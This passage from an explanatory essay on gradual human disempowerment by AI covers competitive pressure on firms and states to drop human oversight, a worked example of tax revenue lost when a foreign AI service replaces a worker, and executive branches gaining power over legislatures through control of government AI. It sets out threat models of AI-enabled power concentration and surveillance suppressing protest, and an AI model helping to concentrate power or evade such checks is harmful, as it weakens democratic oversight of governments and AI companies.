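Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the problem may not be enough. A company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. AI surveillance could also stop protests before they grow. Developers' own behaviour shows that competitive pressure is real, but companies don't always give in to it. OpenAI held back a model in 2026 while its competitors carried on. Resistance is also easiest early, while employers still need workers and governments still need the taxes workers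 pay. The calm job market therefore gives people time to act, but it also makes acting seem less urgent.

### Which countries and institutions would lose most

Countries without large AI companies would lose the most revenue. Suppose a European firm replaces a worker who costs €40,000 with an AI service that costs €32,000, and keeps the €8,000 difference as profit. At the EU's average tax rates, and if all the AI company's income counts as capital income, the firm's government collects:

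| Who does the work | Tax collected at home |
|---|---|
| The employee | €14,800 |
| AI from a domestic company | €7,840 |
| AI from a foreign company that pays no tax there | €1,568 |

The government could put a levy on the imported service, but a levy of €8,000 would make the AI cost as much as the employee, so the firm would have no reason to switch. A levy just below that would wipe out the firm's extra profit and the €1,568 of tax on it, so the government would gain about €6,400, a little less than half of the €13,232 it lost. A higher levy would keep the employee in work, but the firm would be less productive than with the AI. Bastani and colleagues similarly find that when foreigners own the additional capital, European budgets get worse even if governments don't expand public services.

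A country in this position would have less money for an AI regulator and less influence over the companies it needs to supervise. If its ministries ran on foreign AI, another government might also be able to cut off their access. The country could gain some protection by buying from suppliers in several countries or by taxing AI jointly with its neighbours.

Within a country, legislatures would probably lose power to the executive, meaning the president or ministers and the departments they run. Parliaments gained much of their historical influence by controlling taxes. A president who received dividends from the state's AI shares, or negotiated payments directly with a few companies, would have less need to ask the legislature for money. Legislatures also rely on officials to carry out laws and to speak up when a minister breaks them. Courts rely on officials too, because a judge can declare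 an order illegal but needs someone else to stop it.

No direct evidence yet shows that AI has shifted power in this way. But executive branches have an early advantage over legislatures because they choose and run the government's AI. The White House made the September 2026 accord on self-regulation with companies, without a law from Congress. Davidson and colleagues recommend that legislatures build their own technical expertise. A parliament could also require its consent before the government spends money from AI companies, and insist on seeing the instructions that the government's AI systems follow. Parliaments would be wise to do this while ministers still need their votes to raise taxes.
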